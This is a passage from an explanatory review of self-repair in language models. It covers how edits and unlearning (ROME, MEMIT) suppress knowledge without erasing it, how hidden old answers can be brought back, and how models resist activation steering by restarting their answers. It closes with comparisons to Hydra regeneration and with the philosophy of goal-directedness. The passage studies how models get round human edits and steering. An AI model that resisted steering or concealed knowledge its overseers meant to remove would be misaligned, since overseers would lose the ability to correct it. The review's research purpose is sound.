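Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor wants a model to stop preferring "Seattle" to "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. "Seattle" leads by 3 logits. Head A contributes 2, head B contributes 0.5, and the rest of the model contributes 0.5. If A is missing, B contributes 1.5 more.

| Edit | Head A | Head B | Rest of the model | Added suppression | Lead of "Seattle" |
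|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete A | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Delete B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Delete A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delete A, add a suppressing neuron (tested wording) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Same edit, different wording | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

An editor who chooses targets by ablation score can choose the wrong one. Ablating head A or head B lowers the logit by only 0.5, so a third head whose ablation lowered it by 0.6 would look like a better target than either, even though A contributes 2 logits.

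Later components can also offset the edit in the same run. An editor who deletes A expects the lead to drop to 1, but B's response keeps it at 2.5.

An edit can pass its test even though the model can still produce the old behaviour by another route. For example, an editor might train a neuron to subtract 3 logits from "Seattle", which makes the model prefer "Paris" on the tested wording. A different wording doesn't activate the neuron, so "Seattle" leads by 2.5 logits, as it did before the edit.

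This last failure doesn't require self-repair, because the old answer would also survive if B had always contributed 2 logits. The return of an old answer is therefore weak evidence of self-repair on its own.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

The best-known method for changing a single fact is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it along with causal tracing, a form of the restoration test used to choose where to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the tokens of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. It then restores one internal value at a time from the clean run and records how much of the right answer's probability returns.

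In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the text.

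ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP layer, *W*, as a lookup table. The pattern of neuron activations is a key *k*, and the layer's output *Wk* is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
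2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change *W* so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small when the two keys have little in common. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test with 10,000 facts.

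The search in the second step runs the whole model, so its result reflects how later components respond to the edit. If those components lower the logit of "Paris", the search can find a stronger $v_*$ that compensates. ROME can therefore succeed on its target prompt even if same-run repair works against the edit. The search does not compensate in this way for prompts where the model reaches the fact by another route. This follows from how the method works, and Meng and colleagues did not measure self-repair after their edits.

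### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly. They applied ROME at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

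Edit success was almost unrelated to the tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

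Nearly all the edits worked, which is one reason to be careful with this result. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they located facts by zeroing internal vectors, which is closer to ablation. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

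Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. An edit to one layer could then override what the others contribute. They note that this idea is hard to square with the fact that a transformer's layers are not interchangeable and swapping them does great damage. Self-repair could also explain why a component's measured importance is a poor guide to editing. The study can't confirm this, because it measured whether edits succeeded, not how later components responded.

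### Old answers beneath new ones

If a model can retrieve a fact by several routes, it is puzzling that changing one layer can edit that fact at all. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) raise this puzzle in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, citing the Hydra effect. They argue that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, suppress old facts without overwriting them.

To test this, they looked for a single set of weights that every edit depends on. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that zeroes a fixed selection of weights in the edited layer, then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, zeroing the same 10% of the layer's weights made the model rank the old answer above the edited one again in 82% of the new cases. Across three models and both editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%.

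The team trained the mask to bring old answers back, so its success on the training edits is weak evidence that the model still contained those answers. The result on the new edits is stronger evidence. The mask wasn't trained on those facts and couldn't have supplied the answers itself, so the model must still have contained them. However, the new edits involved the same ten kinds of fact as the training edits, and the mask may work less well on other kinds.

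Later layers seem to have strengthened these edits. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much as usual to the answer's logit, and later attention layers then added far more than they normally do. The mask removed most of this extra contribution from attention. The increase is the opposite of what same-run repair would predict for attention, but Holmov and colleagues did not measure whether any later component restored part of the old answer's score. Self-repair was part of the motivation for their study, but they did not report it as a result.

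*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines edited models that return to the old answer on some prompts. It links this to particular attention heads, mostly in later layers, that still carry the old answer, and finds a similar pattern after unlearning. These heads could be backups like those in the name-prediction task, but only if they carry more of the old answer after the edit than before. The finding doesn't establish that increase, so self-repair remains only a possibility.

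Unlearning can hide knowledge in a related way. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much it raised or lowered the probability of an answer, before and after training a model to forget that answer. For most of the methods they tested, the larger change was an increase in the influence of neurons that lowered the answer's probability. If training had erased the knowledge, the neurons that raised the probability should have lost most of their influence.

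The trained model then resembles a case of erasure, with one set of neurons still promoting the answer and another cancelling it. Anything that weakens the second set could bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the models further on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to the forgotten facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 0% to between 14% and 33% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, depending on the unlearning method, and to between 18% and 64% in a Qwen model of the same size.

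The researchers also designed a method that penalises any growth in opposing influence during unlearning. With this method, accuracy recovered to only about 13% in both models. Hidden suppression seems to account for part of the recovery, but some recovery still occurs when training discourages suppression. The study measured the influence of neurons across training and did not test how the model compensates within a single run.

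### Recovery through further training

The recovery in these retraining tests is not self-repair, because the weights change. The same is true of the return of deleted concepts in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. When the researchers removed the half of DistilBERT's neurons most closely tied to place names, its score for recognising names fell from 0.94 to 0.03 out of 1, then rose to 0.92 after two passes through the training data.

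The data for this retraining included place names, so the model could learn the concept again. The neurons that took it over had often responded to similar concepts before the removal, which may have made relearning faster. The result doesn't require other parts of the model to have done the missing neurons' work in the meantime. Before retraining, the model had almost entirely lost the ability, whereas self-repair would have preserved much of it.

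Recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that something survived the edit. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it, and identifies shared syntax as a hidden cause. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares two explanations for such recovery in networks that compute logical clauses. Fine-tuning might push the weights in a roughly random direction that happens to make the erased clause detectable again, or it might undo the erasure. The weights moved almost entirely back along the direction in which the erasure had shifted them, which favours the second explanation. Both studies concern changes to the weights, and neither measures self-repair.

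Erasing one fact from a model can partly restore another that was erased earlier. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) removed three facts in sequence from small models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, using a method that calculates each weight change directly. The first fact linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and the other two concerned the Colosseum and insulin. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 before any edit to 8.91 after the first, then fell to 5.21 after the second and 4.85 after the third.

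The edits lowered the per-token probability of the right answer from about 95% to 0.01%, then raised it to 0.8%. This rise made the fact much easier to detect, but the model was still far from producing it reliably. In a second model, the loss also fell, from 13.20 after the first edit to 9.88 after the last, with a rise in between. It barely changed in the third model, which gave the right answer a low probability even before the edits. Schessl used only one test prompt per fact and one order of edits here. He suspects that each edit redistributes work among the remaining weights, but he did not compare the contributions of individual components, so self-repair is again only a possibility.

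A model can also repair damaged weights by deliberately searching for a new edit, which is different from self-repair. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model used only text problems to work out a repair for a damaged copy of itself. The repair raised the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%.

### Resistance to steering

Steering usually aims to make a model talk about something or behave in a certain way. The strongest doses in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments are a simple form of steering. Qwen's strongest counterweight opposes the model's verdict on the clean run. At the highest dose, it instead added more than 4 logits to the original verdict, offsetting part of the dose's effect within the same run.

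In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a slower kind of resistance. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each response towards an unrelated subject. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team boosted one feature at every generated token and adjusted the strength until the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

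In one example, researchers boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new explanation was mostly sound, but it included a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. The other four models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempt less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Llama-3.3-70B differs from the other models in training as well as size, so the results don't show which of these matters. The restart counts also exclude responses that drifted back to the subject without an explicit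 restart.

To find the features involved, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activity on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, which gave 26 features. Setting these to zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining restarts depended on features outside the set or whether other features compensated for the ablation.

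A restart resembles self-repair in that a disturbance changes the model's computation and later computation partly restores the output, with no change to the weights. But self-repair happens within one forward pass, before the model produces the next token. A restart takes many passes. The model first writes off-topic text, which then becomes part of its input.

Another experiment suggests that this text is enough to cause a restart. The team took the openings of steered responses and had the model continue them with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those with it. Explaining the restarts therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for detecting the steering vector, and steering makes a good correction less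 likely.

The model stays on topic after restarting even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues examined 447 successful restarts and scored the relevance of steered text under three conditions. The average score was 8.7 when no on-topic text came before, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The comparison may exaggerate the other half, because the team selected only successful restarts but did not filter the other continuations for success.

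This resistance could make a model harder to manipulate, but it could also interfere with steering meant to make a model more truthful or safer. McKenzie and colleagues steered models only toward irrelevant subjects, so they don't know how often a model would resist such steering. The rate also depends on the prompt. When they told the model to get back on track if it went off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

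Earlier research found that steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. If that pattern holds more widely, resistance to steering may grow with size, even though repair after ablation weakened with size in the Pythia models. The two trends would be compatible, because the tests disturb the model in different ways and a model that restarts its answer relies on text it has already written.

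### What an editor can do

Before deleting a component, an editor can look for backups by co-ablation and confirm them by freezing their outputs. Deleting the backups as well makes the edit more thorough but risks more damage to unrelated abilities. Gong and colleagues measured this damage in GPT-2 small by comparing the model's predictions on unrelated text before and after deletions, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Deleting the name-mover heads and the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest gave a divergence of 0.14. Deleting the name-mover heads and eight random heads gave 0.24. An editor can use the same check to decide whether removing another backup is worth the added damage.

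Editing several sites to change a fact helps only if those sites cover the routes to the old answer. MEMIT already spreads its edits over several layers, but Holmov and colleagues reversed 70% to 78% of the new MEMIT edits by masking weights in just one of those layers. It may be better to change the information before the routes divide. If heads A and B in the example both copy "Seattle" from what an earlier MLP layer writes about the Space Needle, changing that layer gives both heads the new answer to copy.

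Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found some support for this approach in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two Gemma and one Llama. In one task, they tried to change the sport that a model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They compared the results of fine-tuning different parts of the model, including components chosen for their effect on the output and MLP layers that look up facts about the athlete. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest.

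Edits to the lookup layers held up better when Guo and colleagues asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. They agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing effects on the output is a poor way to choose an edit, but their results suggest that knowing what a component does can still help. They didn't measure self-repair, so the lookup layers may have been better targets because more of the model reads from them.

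Tests of an edit also have to include prompts other than the one used to make it. Paraphrases, other question formats, and questions whose answers should change as a consequence can all reveal a route that the edit missed. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. A steered model needs tests on long responses, because a restart may come only after the first few sentences.

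Briefly training an edited model on unrelated data can also test whether the edit removed knowledge or hid it. The best comparison is a model trained without the forgotten material, which should not gain that knowledge from the unrelated data. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, but it is practical for small models and invented facts. Schessl recommends repeating the tests after every later edit, including edits to unrelated facts, because any change to the weights may undo a successful deletion.

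## Does self-repair resemble biological regeneration?

McGrath and colleagues took the name "Hydra effect" from Greek myth, but Hydra is also a small freshwater polyp that can regrow its head. *Investigating the evolution and features of regeneration using cnidarians* (Macias-Muñoz, 2025) defines regeneration as the ability to regrow missing body parts. Self-repair doesn't meet this definition, because the ablated component stays missing and only some of its effect on the output returns.

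Neural cellular automata, which are simulated grids of cells that can regrow a damaged picture, are a useful intermediate case between language models and living organisms. They are neural networks, like language models, but they rebuild what they have lost. Researchers can also train them with or without damage and compare the results.

### How Hydra regrows its head

Hydra's body is a tube of two cell layers, with a head at one end and a foot at the other. Around 1740, the Genevan naturalist Abraham Trembley cut one in half to find out whether it was a plant or an animal, because people then believed that only plants could regenerate. The Hydra regrew its whole body, which suggested it was a plant, but it also caught prey and turned somersaults, as *Spontaneous electrical low-frequency oscillations* recounts.

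After a polyp is cut across the middle, its cells close the wound within 6 hours and a new head with tentacles forms within 72 hours, according to Macias-Muñoz. Much of the new head comes from existing cells that rearrange themselves. Biologists once thought the process needed no extra cell division, but later research found a zone of dividing cells in polyps cut this way.

Tissue at the wound turns into a head organizer, which directs the cells around it to form a head. *The Wnt/β-catenin/TCF/Sp5/Zic4 Gene Network That Regulates Head Organizer Activity in Hydra* describes how the same organizer maintains the head of an uninjured animal and forms the head of each new polyp that buds from it. The biologist Ethel Browne discovered the organizer when tissue she grafted from one polyp's head made the body of another grow a second head.

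According to *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra*, a whole Hydra can regrow from a piece as small as 0.2 mm across, with about 300 epithelial cells, if the piece contains stem cells from both layers. Even separated cells can clump together and form a complete polyp.

### Pictures that regrow

Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, trained grids of cells to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three set its colour, one sets its opacity, and the other twelve are hidden values that help to guide the picture's growth. Every cell runs the same neural network, which has about 8,000 parameters, and reads only its immediate neighbourhood. One step goes like this:

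1. Each cell reads its own 16 numbers and estimates how each of them changes across the neighbouring cells, horizontally and vertically. This gives 48 inputs.
2. The network converts the inputs into a change to each of the cell's 16 numbers.
3. Each cell has a 50% chance of applying its change in this step.
4. Cells that are almost transparent, and have only such cells around them, reset to zero.

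Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, write the step as

$$y_t=x_t+M_t\odot f(K*x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=g(x_t)\odot g(y_t)\odot y_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the grid, $K*x_t$ is what the cells read, and $f$ is the network. $M_t$ is the random choice of cells to update, $g$ is 1 for living cells and 0 for empty ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

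Each step adds to a cell's state instead of replacing it, an idea that Mordvintsev and colleagues took from residual networks. Transformers are also residual networks, so a run of 96 steps resembles a pass through 96 transformer blocks, except that all the blocks share the same weights and each cell reads only its neighbours.

The team compared three ways of training the network. For a growing model, each training run starts from a single cell and lasts 64 to 96 steps, after which the network is adjusted to bring the result closer to the target picture. This training doesn't cover later steps, and many of the pictures decay or spread out of control if the run continues. For a persistent model, some runs start from pictures the model grew earlier, so it also learns to keep a finished picture stable. Regenerating models are trained the same way as persistent ones, except that the researchers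 first erase circular patches from some of the starting pictures.

Persistent training is meant to make the target picture an attractor, a state to which the system returns from nearby states. A slightly damaged grid may be close enough to return, so models can regrow somewhat even without damage in training. Mordvintsev and colleagues often saw regrowth in persistent models and sometimes in growing ones. Regenerating models regrew much better, especially in the centre of the picture.

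Zuo and colleagues measured the difference with ten models of each kind, half of them trained on a flower and half on a heart. All thirty reproduced their picture accurately at step 96. The researchers then erased a circular patch, waited 80 steps, and calculated

$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{E_{\text{damaged}}-E_{\text{final}}}{E_{\text{damaged}}-E_{\text{before}}}$$

where *E* is the error relative to the target picture. Complete recovery gives 100%, and a negative value means that the picture got worse after the damage. In a separate test without damage, they ran each model for 4,096 steps.

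| Training | Picture intact after 4,096 steps | Recovery, flower | Recovery, heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Persistent | 10 of 10 | −7% | +4% |
| Regenerating | 10 of 10 | +85% | +99% |

Each recovery figure is an average over only five models, and for the heart the difference between growing and regenerating models is statistically uncertain. The persistent models also recovered less than the 2020 description suggests. Regrowth without damage training may depend on the shape. In *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), researchers cut a block caterpillar in half. It regrew 99% of its blocks after damage training but only 30% without it, while a tree showed some ability to regrow without the training.

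Noise in training might also help. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), the computer scientist Sebastian Risi says these automata regenerate partly because their updates are random, which forces the network to develop ways of coping with unpredictability. He and two colleagues tested a related idea by adding a memory in which an automaton could store the picture pixel by pixel. The automaton relied on this memory when trained without noise, but training with noise made it rely more on the learned rule, which could resist the noise.

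But random updates alone don't seem to be enough for regrowth. All thirty models in Zuo and colleagues' comparison were trained with random updates, and only those also trained on damaged pictures recovered well. Mordvintsev and colleagues liken the random updates to dropout, so this result is a hint that small random interruptions in training don't necessarily prepare a model for larger damage, though it comes from a very different kind of network.

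### What the damage removes

| | Hydra | Regenerating automaton | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What returns | The missing body part | The missing part of the picture | Part of the lost output |
| Time needed | About three days for a head | About 45 steps | The rest of one forward pass |
| Damage it can withstand | Loss of most of the body | Loss of half the structure in one test | Loss of some heads or a middle layer |
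| Preparation for damage | Uncertain | Damage in training | None, or dropout |

The most important difference between self-repair in language models and biological regeneration is what the damage removes. Cutting a Hydra removes cells, but the remaining cells still have the animal's genome, and *Plasticity of body axis polarity in Hydra regeneration under constraints* notes that tissue from anywhere in the gastric tube can form a head. In an automaton, erasing part of a picture changes the state of some cells but not the network that all the cells run. In both cases, what remains still contains the instructions for building the missing part.

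Ablating an attention head removes part of the mechanism itself. Each head has its own weights, so a later head can replace it only if training happened to give the later head a similar ability. This helps explain why a Hydra can regrow from 300 cells, while zeroing three internal values was enough to ruin a language model with 72 billion parameters. The equivalent test for an automaton would be to delete some of its network's 8,000 parameters, which would affect every cell at every step. The recovery figures above don't cover that kind of damage.

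Regrowth is also gradual. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), a damaged picture fills in over about 45 steps, and a Hydra takes longer to regrow its head if the cut is further down the body. Each stage starts from the result of the last one, and the new part remains once complete.

A language model can repair an ablation only in the layers that follow it, whereas an automaton can keep taking steps. If each later layer restored a fifth of what was still missing, five layers would leave about a third of the original deficit (0.8⁵), and twenty would leave about 1%. The Chinchilla results don't suggest such a gradual repair, since most of the attention response to ablating layer 18 came from a single later layer.

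The repair doesn't carry over to the next run either. If an editor deletes a head permanently, later layers have to offset the same loss at every token, and they do no better the thousandth time than the first. (A steered model that restarts its answer does recover over many tokens, but it does so by reading its own text.)

Some animals seem to regenerate towards a stored target. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe flatworms in which researchers changed a set point for body shape that the DNA doesn't hard-code. The worms grew two heads, and pieces cut from them regenerated as two-headed worms without further treatment. An automaton has no explicit target while it runs, because only the training procedure uses the target picture. Each cell just reacts to its neighbours, but many damaged states still lead back to the same picture.

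Researchers haven't identified any component of a language model that compares the output with a target. The final normalisation doesn't make this comparison, since the amount it restores barely depends on what the missing head contributed.

Hydra may be closer to language models in how the ability arose. Biologists don't know whether regeneration evolved once or several times, and Macias-Muñoz notes that asexual reproduction may make it easier. The head organizer also forms buds and maintains uninjured heads, so regrowth after injury could partly be a by-product of these functions. Self-repair could likewise be a by-product of copy suppression and other processes that improve predictions on ordinary text. Natural dropout, if it occurs, would be more like damaging automata during training so that they learn to regenerate.

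### Sails and oars

Ablation is more like deleting a gene than cutting off a body part, because it removes part of the mechanism. Many gene deletions have little visible effect, partly because of degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts it with redundancy in the engineering sense, where the spare is a copy of the original. A boat with sails and oars is an example of degeneracy, because the two are built differently but either can move the boat.

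Automata can develop redundancy in this literal sense. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that when he trained one to withstand damage to an animal's eyes, the animal developed three eyes.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are more like what biologists call degenerate elements, which differ in structure but can perform the same function, than like identical spares, since only four of the eight behave much like name-mover heads. Degenerate elements also tend to have other functions, and the backup heads seem to have their own uses in ordinary text.

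Degeneracy describes only part of self-repair. A backup head that copies "Mary" fits because it does the missing heads' job. A copy-suppression head that subtracts less does a different job, and a smaller divisor doesn't do the missing heads' job either. When researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the backup response supplied about half of the net repair. Degeneracy may account for less than that, since part of the backup response may be weaker cancellation.

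Degeneracy also doesn't separate self-repair from spare capacity. If several components already contribute to a task, a model may still perform it after one is ablated, even if the others don't contribute more. Degeneracy can explain why a model has other components that can do the job, but not why they do more of it when the usual ones are missing.

McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same heads act as replacements in different contexts. Degeneracy suggests that they often wouldn't, because structurally different components overlap only partly in what they can do. A head that can replace a name-mover head in one kind of sentence might be useless in another.

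### Is self-repair goal-directed?

A system that reaches the same result despite interference can seem to have a goal. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by this kind of behaviour, without assuming a mind. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains Nagel's two criteria. A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from that state.

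The control of water in mammals' blood meets both criteria. Water normally makes up about 90% of the blood. When a mammal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, which brings the level back towards 90%.

Self-repair can also look like a return to a goal state after a disturbance. If the goal state in GPT-2 small is a lead of about 2.6 logits for "Mary", ablating the three name-mover heads is a large disturbance, but other components adjust and the lead falls by only 0.28. The adjustment can also happen through different components. In Pythia-1B, a single backup head supplied nearly all of the positive response, but when researchers froze it, the copy-suppression heads apparently made up most of the difference. Compensation can also work in the other direction, since ablating a head that suppresses a name often makes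 a later head suppress it more.

A marble in a bowl also meets these criteria. It rolls back to the bottom after a moderate push in any direction, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. To exclude such cases, Nagel added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of another at the same moment.

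Nagel's condition doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers five readings and finds a problem with each. The last column of the table applies these readings to self-repair in the name-prediction task.

| What must be independent | Problem with this reading | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature passes | Passes |
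| Two restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes | Passes, if backup and copy-suppression heads count as the two forces |
| Two restoring forces that also act in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood | Unclear |
| The disturbance and the restoring force | Most goal-directed systems fail, because the two balance each other | Fails, because the response depends on the loss |
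| The disturbance and the restoring force, apart from any balance that the system itself creates | A marble in a bowl passes | Passes for heads and neurons |

Nagel proposed the last reading in reply to criticism and illustrated it with the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. The governor's arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The balance therefore depends on how the machine is built, not only on a law of nature.

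Freezing a backup head disconnects it in much the same way, because its output no longer depends on the name-mover heads. That connection comes from the trained weights, and the transformer's design doesn't require it. Normalisation fits the comparison less well, because any model with a normalisation step rescales its output, whatever its training.

But a marble in a bowl also meets Nagel's condition, as Bedau points out, because shattering the bowl disconnects the push from the force that returns the marble. Meeting the condition is therefore not enough to show that self-repair has a goal.

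Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest a simpler description, in which a counterweight changes its contribution by a fixed amount for each unit of signal lost, with the same coefficient as on the clean run. This requires no information about the right answer or how far the output has moved.

Overcorrection supports this description. Suppose that a disturbance would lower the output by *d*. In a simple feedback loop of strength *K*, the response depends on the deviation *e* that remains:

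$$e=d-Ke\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=\frac{d}{1+K}$$

With *K* = 4, the loop removes four fifths of the disturbance. It can't settle above the original level for any positive *K*, because the response shrinks along with the deviation. If the response depends on the disturbance instead, with a coefficient *c*, then

$$e=d-cd=(1-c)\,d$$

and any *c* above 1 overcorrects. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits of a 0.5-logit deficit, so its *c* was about 1.1. This is hard to explain if the remaining error drives the response.

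On some accounts, a system with a fixed proportional response can still have a goal. Nagel counted an engine with a Watt governor as goal-directed with respect to a certain speed, even though the governor works through a fixed linkage and responds only to speed. Some philosophers also count thermostats as goal-directed. On these accounts, a fixed coefficient in a model's weights is no reason to deny that self-repair is goal-directed.

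But the governor forms a feedback loop with the engine. When it cuts the steam, the engine slows down and its arms move again. In a single forward pass, a backup head can't affect earlier heads or respond to the result of its own output. It is more like a heating system that sets the boiler according to an outdoor thermometer. This keeps a house at a steady temperature when the weather changes, but the system doesn't react if someone leaves a window open.

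Copy-suppression heads most resemble a governor, because they respond to the strength of a prediction by lowering it. This may be why they could take over from the frozen head in Pythia-1B. But each head acts only once per token. Self-repair, at least where it works well, therefore counts as goal-directed on accounts that require only plastic and persistent behaviour, but it is a weak candidate on accounts that require feedback.

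*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, since a system's classification may depend on the observer's perspective and assumptions. Bedau responds to a version of this idea by arguing that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't make the bowl and marble goal-directed. In his view, purely descriptive accounts fail because they leave out value. A stable lead for "Mary" would then have to be good in some relevant sense, which an ablation experiment can't establish.

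Experiments could at least narrow down what the goal of self-repair would be. It might be to rank the right answer first, or to restore whatever the intact model would have produced. It can't simply be to maximize the right answer's lead, because Qwen's strongest counterweight lowers the correct verdict's margin by about 2.9 logits on the clean run. Prompts that the model normally gets wrong could distinguish the first two possibilities. If the goal is to rank the right answer first, self-repair should be weaker on those prompts, whereas a fixed coupling would restore the wrong answer just as readily. The main name-prediction experiments can't settle this, because the models almost always gave the right name. Ahmad and colleagues' experiments can't either, because they kept only statements that the models judged correctly.
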